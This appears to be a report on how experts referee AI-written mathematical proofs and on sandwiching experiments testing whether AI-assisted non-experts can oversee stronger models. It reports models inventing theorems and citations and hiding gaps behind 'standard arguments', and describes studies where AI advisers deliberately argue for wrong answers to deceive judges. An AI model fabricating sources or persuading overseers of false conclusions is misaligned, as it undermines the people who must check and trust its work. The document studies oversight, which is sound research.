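| Final verdict | Solutions | Referees unanimous | Referees split | Individual grades not given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essentially flawless | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Minor revisions | 12 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Major revisions | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
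| Reject | 19 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 39 | 22 | 2 | 15 |

One of the two splits was about presentation. One referee considered submission 1A (system A's answer to problem 1) essentially flawless, while another asked for minor revisions because some of its statements were hard to understand. Both thought the mathematics was correct.

The other split, over submission 8A, was about whether a gap in the proof could be repaired. Problem 8 concerned matroids, abstract structures that arise in geometry and combinatorics. The proof depended on a statement that the model presented as a known fact, with two citations, but one of the cited works proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees agreed that the statement was not in the literature, that it was probably true, and that proving it would take substantial work. They spent a lot of time looking for a proof themselves and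 came up with some ideas. They debated whether to reject the submission or ask for major revisions, which meant predicting whether the missing proof could be found. The editors rejected it.

This is far more agreement than journal referees usually reach. Treating each of the 24 solutions as having two referees gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.87, compared with a mean of 0.17 in the studies of journals. Even if the referees had split on all the other 15 solutions, kappa would be about 0.33. The true figure is probably much closer to 0.87, because the summaries for those 15 describe no dispute about whether a proof works.

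All four systems solved problem 7 with a valid counterexample, but the referees had different tastes in write-ups. One called submission 7A the closest to something a mathematician might write. Another comment ranked 7C among the two best-written solutions, although its author had mentioned the method of calculation only once, in passing.

The shared standard of proof only partly explains the high agreement. The solutions varied enormously in quality, which raises any measure of reliability. At least five of the 19 rejected solutions included a statement by the model that the proof was incomplete, and two others were attempted proofs of false statements. The referees' comments show that they could also compare the solutions with the human proofs. The referees were not fully independent, because they worked at the same meeting and could ask one another mathematical questions, although the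 editors told them to make their own judgements.

### Errors that a non-specialist could miss

Submission 5C shows why the choice of referees matters. Problem 5 concerned an equation for a quantity that spreads like heat while random noise disturbs it. The question was whether the system has at most one *invariant measure*, a statistical pattern that persists once the system reaches it. The model claimed a complete proof. Its argument needed a certain property to hold from every starting point, but the result it cited guarantees the property only from *almost* every starting point, which allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. Getting from "almost every" to "every" was the main difficulty of the problem, and the incorrect citation hid it.

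All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors noted that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error. A panel of ten mathematicians from other fields might have approved the proof, because the model had handled the easier half of the argument correctly and had labelled the crucial property as the key point. The case is good evidence for coverage but not for reach, because one specialist could recognise the mistake alone.

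In many of the AI-written proofs, the models wrote out routine steps in meticulous detail but gave too little detail on the hardest ones, sometimes remarking that a claim followed from "standard arguments". In submission 4C, the model invented a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. All three referees noticed this. On problem 3, two systems that used the same OpenAI model relied on very similar pairs of unproved lemmas and credited the lemmas to papers that do not contain them. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of these lemmas.

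A referee who spot-checked a few steps of such a proof would mostly pick sound ones. This is a practical version of the worry about AI trained to win approval, since its mistakes may be in the steps a hurried reader accepts without checking. First Proof's referees looked at those steps, but each had only a few solutions to read and two days to read them.

### A penalty for wrong proofs

Before the third batch, in October 2026, a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof. If the referees caught the error, the system scored no worse than if it had left the problem blank, and if they missed it, the system gained a point. First Proof (2026) therefore introduced negative scores. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scale ran from −1 to 1 and that an average of at least 0.5 for correctness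 counted as a correct solution.

If a blank scores 0, a correct proof 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof raises the expected score only if the proof is more likely to be right than wrong. A proof with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. But the penalty discourages such submissions only if referees catch enough of the wrong proofs. If they marked half of all wrong proofs as correct, the same proof would have an expected score of 0.3 + 0.35 − 0.35, or 0.3, and submitting it would be better than leaving a blank.

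First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that referees also began to mark correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately. Thirty referees again met for two days, this time to grade five systems on ten new problems. ProofCouncil, a harness whose team includes researchers at ETH Zurich, answered nine correctly at a cost of $1,888. In June it had solved six of the nine problems it answered, and the server error had kept it from answering the tenth. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without a harness, answered seven of the new problems correctly for $36. Each of the ten was solved by at least one system. A system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, made major errors in every solution it submitted. Siege, a system from Anthropic, left some problems blank.

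The referees were less impressed by the citations and exposition. They judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and seven of ProofCouncil's, cited earlier research adequately. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition. First Proof's chart of the results shows such averages, which can conceal disagreement among the referees.

### The cost of refereeing

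In June, thirty referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced all ten of its solutions for $117. Williams told Scientific American that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task", and First Proof paid its graders.

University-level proofs take less time to grade. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Its 48 evaluators spent over 1,000 hours on them, roughly three-quarters of an hour per proof. Where possible, two experts in the relevant field independently graded each problem's solutions on a six-step scale from 0 to 1, and a third settled any disagreement. In First Proof, an editorial board read the referees' reports and settled disagreements.

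A third referee is useful when two disagree about a particular step, because the third can examine the step and show the others what they missed. One would have been less useful for submission 8A, because the referees already agreed about what was missing from the proof. Another referee could only have added an opinion on whether someone would manage to supply it.

Gonzalez and colleagues tested AI judges, which could save expert time by grading proofs, but found them too lenient. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the human experts passed 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.5's scores were up to 0.18 too high on average. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be stricter.

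Similar doubts apply to results that only an AI has checked. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues ran their own harness on First Proof's June problems, and an AI verifier accepted complete proofs of nine of them, including problem 4, which all four systems in the official test had failed. Their harness continued some searches for longer, so it may have found better proofs, but the verifier may also have accepted flawed ones. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the verifier's verdicts from expert validation.

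### What a proof checker leaves to the experts

A formal proof removes most of the referees' labour, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement says what the mathematician meant.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. If a translator writes this in Lean but forgets the word "positive", the numbers 0, 1 and 1 satisfy the equation, and Lean would accept a very short "disproof" of a true theorem. If the translator instead adds a condition that no numbers can meet, such as requiring *a* to be both even and odd, the statement becomes true because it applies to nothing, and it is just as easy to prove. Both proofs would be valid, but neither would establish whether Fermat's theorem is true.

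Anyone can spot these slips in a line of arithmetic, but a research theorem may depend on dozens of definitions, and an error in any of them can change the theorem's meaning. Checking the statement and its definitions is still much less work than refereeing the whole proof, since the experts can ignore the steps.

Even this check can fall behind the release of new proofs. In early October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open mathematical problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% (about 156) came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from the full collection and repaired 14 others. At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per solution, refereeing all 372 by hand would take more than 550 expert-days.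 First Proof limited its solutions to 12 pages, so longer papers could take more time.

### The Yang–Mills committee

The five physicists who accepted OpenAI's proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory in November 2026 had this job. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the hard part of judging such a result. In an earlier statement, on November 3, Douglas and colleagues said they were comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the formal proof matched the written one.

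In the comparison, the committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. Lean could not have detected this, because the proof of the weaker theorem contained no mistake. The physicists used their expertise to formulate stronger tests, which changed what the computer check established. OpenAI's submission passed these tests.

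They also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind its construction. According to Mint, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the prize problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. A proof checker would not detect a missing citation, because citations don't affect a proof's validity. First Proof's referees found similar omissions. On problem 2 in June, some systems copied terminology and even labels from a paper by Richard Schwartz without citing it.

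*The Shepherds Release the Flock*, from the Columbia blog that has criticised the project throughout, describes the committee's assessments as mainly checking that the Lean code matches the prose claims. This is fair, but the check was worth making because OpenAI's original test had been too weak. The blog's other objection, that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence that the prize problem excludes, is harder to answer. Lean can't settle this, because the dispute is about what the prize problem was meant to require, not whether a proof is valid.

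OpenAI had also approached the committee, which initially kept the material private while it worked. On November 25 the committee released everything it still held, marked as unassessed, and said it would not delay future releases until physicists had openly discussed the policy. Publication lets many more people check the statement. According to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof within hours of the earlier release of the Lean code.

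### Why other fields may not do as well

First Proof's results suggest that for a proof of ordinary length, one well-chosen referee is nearly as good as a panel. In all 24 cases where the individual grades are known, every referee who gave a grade agreed with the final verdict on whether the solution passed. The extra referees guarded against an oversight, which could matter a great deal for an important theorem, but they did not enable the panel to judge anything that one referee could not. The problems were unlikely to require more than one referee's expertise, since each already had a short human proof and the organisers had looked for referees in the right field.

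The Yang–Mills case comes closer to showing that a panel can judge work beyond its members' individual abilities, because five people gave a sound verdict on a proof that none of them claimed to fully understand. But they could do this mostly because of Lean. Without it, the committee would have been in much the same position as the Kepler referees.

Refereeing is also easier in mathematics because, by convention, the author has to justify every step. A referee can therefore reject a proof without knowing whether the missing step is true. The referees of submission 8A could refuse to pass the proof even though they thought the unproved claim was probably right. A hospital panel can't apply that rule to an AI's treatment plan, because hardly any plan has complete evidence behind every decision, and the patient still needs treatment if the panel rejects it.

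Experts in other fields can't always settle a disagreement by pointing to a mistake. The three psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies could agree on every word of a reply and still disagree about whether it was good. Mathematicians face a similar problem when they judge whether a proof reads well or a theorem deserves a prize. Other panels can borrow part of the mathematicians' method by separating checkable claims, such as a dose or a citation, from judgements that depend on a standard. High agreement on the checkable claims would be no reason to expect the same agreement on the judgements.

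## Sandwiching experiments: assisted non-experts scored against experts

First Proof needed thirty mathematicians for two days to grade 39 short proofs, and many fields could not spare that many experts. Non-experts could instead judge the work with an AI's help. The AI may be mistaken or may mislead them, so researchers need to test whether people who rely on it reach the right verdicts. *Sandwiching* experiments test this on tasks that experts can still judge.

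Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed it in 2021. The model is "sandwiched" between people who are worse than it at a task and people who are better. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, carried out an early version of the experiment and describe three roles:

- *Non-experts* know what they want from the model, but lack the knowledge or skill to check its work reliably.
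- *The model* has most of that knowledge, but does not reliably use it as they want.
- *Experts* can judge the result, and take part only at the end.

Cotra's example was medical advice. A model like GPT-3 had been trained on more medical research than any doctor could read, along with discredited studies and bad advice from social media. In a sandwiching experiment, people with no medical training would try to get the model to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. When they were satisfied, doctors would check the results.

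The experts stay out until the final scoring because the non-experts represent everyone in a future where AI outperforms every specialist. Nobody could correct our mistakes in that future, so a method that works only with a doctor's hints would be useless. In the experiment, the doctors' scores show whether the method worked before anyone depends on it.

The method succeeds if the model performs about as well under the non-experts' supervision as it would under the experts'. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same measure for people who want software but can't fully specify or check it. Bowman and colleagues add that the non-experts should have good reason to be confident in the result, since in real use they would have to decide for themselves when to trust the model.

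### Substitutes for live experts

Live experts are expensive, so most researchers replace them with an answer key that experts wrote or checked earlier. This restricts the experiment to questions with short, definite answers. It also leaves out part of Cotra's design, the comparison with how well an expert would have supervised the same model.

Other researchers create an expert artificially by letting an adviser read a text that the judge can't see. The judge can't know the answer beforehand, which makes the results easier to interpret. But the judge lacks only access to the text, and would usually understand the crucial sentence of a short story if shown it. A layperson may not understand the crucial sentence of a surgery textbook even after reading it.

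### The first experiments, in 2022 and 2023

Bowman and colleagues scored participants against an answer key on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of questions from practice exams for school pupils, students and professionals. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the help of a chatbot and then another 100 without it.

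| | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with the chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model's best result alone. This closed roughly 40% of the gap between the model and the experts on both sets, and voting raised that share to about half on MMLU and 72% on QuALITY. However, the expert figures come from outside the experiment. The MMLU figure is a guess at how a committee of experts would do, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who had no time limit.

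The table leaves out one person from each group. These two scored 84% and 89% without help, higher than the model. Removing them makes sense because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but it leaves only four people per task and makes it harder to see cases where help fails. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers could not. This probably mattered little, since their accuracy with the chatbot barely improved between the first and second halves.

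The participants did not know when to trust their answers. The weighted vote had the highest confidence on the scale for 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but 19% of those answers were wrong.

It is also unclear whether people did well because they caught the chatbot's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation for MMLU, that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. The scores fit this explanation well. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 57%. If that person instead copies the rest from a chatbot that is right 57% of the time, the score rises to 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which is what the participants achieved. The match is partly luck, because the chatbot was probably less accurate than usual on questions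 that people found hard. Still, participants could have made the whole gain without noticing any of the chatbot's errors.

Recchia and colleagues also found that people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot about an MMLU question were less likely to get it right. That is weaker evidence, since people probably asked more about harder questions. Their explanation also doesn't account for the QuALITY result, where participants could ask for a quotation and find it in the story. But if copying explains the MMLU result, the benefit will disappear once users have no knowledge that the models lack.

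In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) studied advisers who deliberately argue for wrong answers. Each question had two possible answers and was about a QuALITY story that the advisers could read but the judge could not. In *debate*, two advisers argued for opposite answers. In *consultancy*, one adviser argued for an answer chosen at random, and so was wrong half the time. The advisers could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, served as both judges and advisers, and in some sessions GPT-4 was the adviser.

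| Advisers | Sessions | Judge correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human debate | 154 | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% |

Human debate raised judges' accuracy from 50%, since they could only guess before the session, to 84%. Michael and colleagues estimated the maximum achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key. Debate therefore closed 80% of the gap between guessing and that maximum, although judges saw an average of only 3.5% of each story.

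Debate beat consultancy only when the advisers were human, probably because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges did worse when GPT-4 argued for the right answer, perhaps because its clumsy lies were easier to recognise than its honest arguments. In just over half of the mistaken verdicts after human consultancy, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, whereas an opponent in a debate has a reason to reveal it.

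Michael and colleagues infer that as advisers become more skilled, debate becomes more useful and consultancy less useful. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing one AI model with a group of student debaters. The researchers also added consultancy and the AI advisers several months into the study, when some judges already had a lot of practice.

### Comparing help with simply trusting the model

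If people do better with an AI's help than without it, the help seems to work. But they might have done better still by accepting whatever the AI said. In this invented example, people answer 100 questions, and the model on its own gets 80 of them right:

| | Correct when the model is right (80 questions) | Correct when the model is wrong (20 questions) | Total correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
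| People working alone | 46 | 9 | 55 |
| People with the model's help | 66 | 6 | 72 |
| Trusting the model every time | 80 | 0 | 80 |

With help, people improve from 55 to 72, which would look like a success in a study that compared only the first two rows. But they correct 6 of the model's wrong answers and reject 14 of its right ones, so they score 8 points below the model. Assisted people beat the model only if they correct more wrong answers than they reject right ones. In this example, they also answer fewer of the questions the model gets wrong correctly than people who never consulted it.

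Accuracy is not always the right measure. If each of the model's 20 errors would kill a patient, and rejecting a good answer only leads to a second opinion, catching 6 errors justifies 14 false alarms. Always trusting the model catches no errors, and would be disastrous if the model were deceptive. A method that beats this baseline is therefore not necessarily safe. But if assisted people score below it, they may have done better than they did alone only because they copied the model most of the time.

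In a study like Michael and colleagues', a consultant who argues for a random answer is right half the time, so a judge who always trusted the consultant would score 50%. This low baseline makes it easy for judges to look discerning. Real AI models are usually meant to give the right answer and often do, so it is much harder for a judge to do better than trusting them.

### Two tests with a model that was usually right

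Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which the model was right 75% of the time. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly lower than the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the model's answers. The model was wrong 192 times, and participants gave the right answer in 72 of those cases. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers.

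In 40 of the 72 corrections, people exercised real oversight by catching the model in a contradiction, working out the answer by questioning it in several ways, or both. In another 20, the model had simply switched to the right answer during the conversation.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (73% with the arguments and 69% without), but the arguments did make people more accurate when the model's original answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

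In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, researching each one online for about 20 minutes, or about 16 hours in total. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up to help them check its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Neither group was more accurate than GPT-4 alone.

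The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An argument for a wrong answer can contain many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may feel reassured about the conclusion. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each right answer did not prevent this.

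Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. Because the group was small, its scores varied widely, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random, the comparison doesn't establish that seeing GPT-4's answers held people back.

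*Confirmation Bias* (2026), the version published at the AI conference AAAI, cautions that its results apply only to these simple methods. The list of research points was also weak help, since experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to be useful.

### Debate with people who already have an opinion

People who judge an AI's work often have an opinion about the subject already, unlike the judges in Michael and colleagues' study, who had none about the stories. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which acted as either two debaters or one consultant. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers.

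| | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream judges | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical judges | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All judges | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate. It made the sceptics more accurate, and their results with debate and consultancy did not differ significantly.

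The consultant again argued for a random side, and the judges often accepted its conclusion. The published breakdown implies the judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. Mainstream judges accepted a wrong consultant's conclusion 71% of the time, and sceptics 53%. People who accept the scientific consensus may be more willing to believe a fluent argument with citations, but the overall difference in accuracy between the two groups after consultancy could be chance (p = 0.11).

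Debate's advantage also depends on the consultant being wrong half the time. If the consultant had been right on 70% of the claims and judges had responded in the same way, they would have been right 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37%, or 70% of the time, the same as after debate. With an even more accurate consultant, judges would have been right more often after consultancy than after debate.

In October, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) published a larger set of experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The experiments had 507 participants and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. The questions were about little-known technologies such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half the participants began with a false belief about the technology in their question. Each person judged only one question, so nobody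 could learn from earlier rounds.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The questions had two options, so even after a debate people scored only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing.

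Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into small panels and weighted their votes by confidence. The panels chose the right answer 65.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% for individuals. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding added nothing. As with grant reviewers, most of the benefit of a panel could be had by combining separate judgements.

The researchers also used AI models weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 as judges, with mixed results. After debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, and three others hardly changed or improved slightly. Of these five changes, only GPT-5.2's was statistically significant. A much smaller open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%.

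Most of the AI judges had little room to improve, so this may not be the human strength that the paper's title suggests. The five larger ones were already right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, far more often than people were after it. Asking one of these models directly would therefore have given more accurate answers than having people judge the debate. The comparison puts people at a disadvantage, because the researchers deliberately included many with false beliefs and the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training.

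To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold true or false beliefs about each technology. Accuracy before the debate was then near 50%, and debate significantly improved it for two of the five larger models, GPT-4o (by 7 percentage points) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (by 10). But a model that keeps a false belief after a debate may only be following its instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether AI judges can revise their answers.

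### Whether judges find the real flaw

In most of these studies, a judge had to choose between two answers, so a guess was right half the time. A judge could also reject a bad argument for a bad reason, and the score would not show it. The judge's reasons matter if people want to correct the work or know whether the same judge will cope with harder questions.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five collections of questions with worked solutions, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts checked the solutions and recorded where the flawed ones went wrong or what the error was. This allows a stricter test, in which researchers can give a flawed solution to an assisted non-expert and see whether that person finds the same error as the experts. In a study of debate, they can also check whether the honest adviser wins by pointing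 out the real flaw or by making a persuasive but false objection.

Identifying a flaw is much harder than telling whether a sentence has one. When a lawyer judged individual sentences in AI-written legal arguments, the lawyer agreed with the experts on whether a sentence was flawed 90% of the time. But for the flawed sentences, the lawyer named the same fault only 59% of the time. For medical questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4, the figures for a single clinician were 58% and 34%. Some of the mismatches may not be real disagreements, because a sentence can have two faults and an AI model judged whether two descriptions meant the same thing.

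Sandwiching also requires experts who outperform the model, but on most of the collections they no longer clearly do. Nearly all the AI models that Recchia and colleagues tested did better than the single clinician on the medical questions. Experts were clearly ahead of every model only on Lojban, and the newest model tested dates from early 2025. The other collections are still useful for testing a weaker AI as the judge of a stronger one's work. Some reference answers are also in doubt, since neither of two clinicians chose the official answer to 97 of the 319 medical questions, and the researchers set those 97 aside.

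### How much of the gap to experts help closes

The table compares the studies' main results. The last column shows the score for following one adviser without question, which is 50% wherever the researchers assigned the adviser's side at random. For Bowman and colleagues, the column gives the model's best score.

| Study | People alone | People with help | Following one adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
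| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | 57% | 75% | 66% |
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | 49% | 77% | 67% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | about 50% | 84% | 50% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63% | 70% | 50% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41% | 58% | 50% |
| Recchia and colleagues, chatbot | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research | 73% | 74% | 75% |

In every study but the last, non-experts clearly did better with help than alone. They also did better than they would have by following one adviser when the adviser was wrong half the time, or when they could add something the model lacked, such as facts they knew or a quotation they could check. They did not when the model was usually right and they knew little about the subject. Unfortunately, this is when people would most want help, because it resembles a non-expert judging the work of a strong AI.

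Other research on people working with AI fits this pattern. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than whichever was better alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding people usually made the result worse.

None of the studies in the table measured the remaining gap to experts as Cotra proposed. Bowman and colleagues took their expert scores from other sources, and Michael and colleagues estimated theirs from the advisers' opinions of the answer key. In the other three studies, the key is right by definition, but a practising lawyer or surgeon judging the same arguments in the same time would probably make some mistakes. The largest measured gains came from the studies that used QuALITY, where non-experts could understand the evidence once they saw it. The results are therefore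 much more encouraging about people who lack time or access to a text than about people who lack expertise.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) argues that selectively combining human and AI judgements could beat either alone, because people and AI make different kinds of errors. It compares people working alone and with two kinds of help against a majority vote of 20 answers from GPT-5-mini, a more demanding baseline than a single answer.

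Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that when people and an AI checked facts in AI-written text, combining their ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than relying on either alone. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found.

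A panel could save its experts' time the same way, by sending them only the cases where the AI's confidence is low. But the experts would then never see the AI's high-confidence mistakes, so the panel would also need to send them a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

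## What expert answers can and cannot show about harder tasks

Researchers run sandwiching experiments on tasks that experts can check in order to learn about tasks that nobody can check. The inference has three premises:

1. The experts' answers are right.
2. The method under test brings non-experts close to those answers.
3. A method that does this where experts can check will also work where they can't.

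If all three are true, people could use the same method to supervise an AI that outperforms every specialist.

### How often an expert answer key is wrong

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI models, in subjects from mathematics to classical ballet. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and answers and competed for $500,000 in prizes. A sandwiching experiment on questions this hard would need a similar answer key, though the exam is not itself a sandwiching experiment.

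The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that the exam's organisers wanted questions that AI could not answer. They tried each question on several models and rejected it if the models got it right. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter.

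The filter also favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that solves such a question correctly won't match the key. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key, and no model matched one, those 2,100 attempts would make up 16% of the 13,000 that passed. Human reviewers then looked at the questions, but the organisers did not expect them to verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes.

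Several groups have since audited the exam. Phan and colleagues had experts check 300 questions, removed or revised others with similar problems, and then had experts check 300 more. They also ran a separate review of the biology, chemistry and health questions. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI to compare the biology and chemistry answers with published research, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*.

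| Audit | Questions | Share at fault | What counted as a fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phan and colleagues, second round | Whole exam | 15.4% | Experts disagreed, after a reply from the author |
| Phan and colleagues, separate review | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% | Several experts reviewed the answer and disagreed with it |
| The same review, stricter rule | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% | One expert disagreed |
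| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% | The answer was wrong or misleading |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only questions | About 26% | The team changed the question or its answer |

The rates differ partly because the auditors used different rules. Phan and colleagues defend using several reviewers by citing cases in which one of them knew something essential, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed an answer. Some answers also came from contributors' own experiments, which an outsider can't easily look up. But the other reviewers can overrule the only one who noticed a mistake, so the true error rate for these subjects could be above 18%.

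Zhai and colleagues had outside experts judge each question, answer and explanation separately, while several AI models attempted the question repeatedly. Two independent teams of experts then proposed repairs to faulty items, and other experts made the final choice. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689.

Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. The 26% in the table comes from comparing the published scores. For most models, correcting the exam raised the overall score by about 26% as much as it raised the score on questions whose wording or answer had changed, so those questions probably made up about 26% of the exam. Some of them had only a formatting problem.

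The corrections made a large difference to the scores:

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

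After the corrections, every model did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole, as we would expect if many of those questions had passed the original filter because their official answers were wrong, not because they were hard. However, AI models also suggested repairs, so the new key may be biased towards answers that models tend to give. The auditors were also more likely to notice an error in the key when the models disagreed with it, and could more easily have missed errors that the models shared.

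The faults had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. *Calibration error* measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. The model had often been confident in correct answers that the original key marked wrong.

### What a faulty key does to a score

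Suppose an experiment uses questions with four options, and the experts' key is right 85% of the time. A person who is truly right 95% of the time takes the test, and the person's errors are independent of the experts'. They give the same answer in two situations:

- Both are right, which happens on 0.95 × 0.85, or 80.75%, of questions.
- Both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option, which happens on 0.05 × 0.15 × 1/3, or 0.25%, of questions.

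The person therefore scores 81%. Someone who copies the experts scores 100% but is right only 85% of the time. On three-quarters of the questions where the first person loses marks, that person was right and the key was wrong. As a method improves, a larger share of its apparent mistakes are mistakes in the key.

The faulty key does less harm when researchers want to compare two methods. In this example, a person's expected score is 5% plus 0.8 times the person's true accuracy, so a method that raises accuracy by 10 percentage points raises the expected score by 8. With enough questions, the more accurate method still scores higher. Similarly, Zhai and colleagues report scores for seven models on both versions of Humanity's Last Exam, and the corrections did not change the models' ranking.

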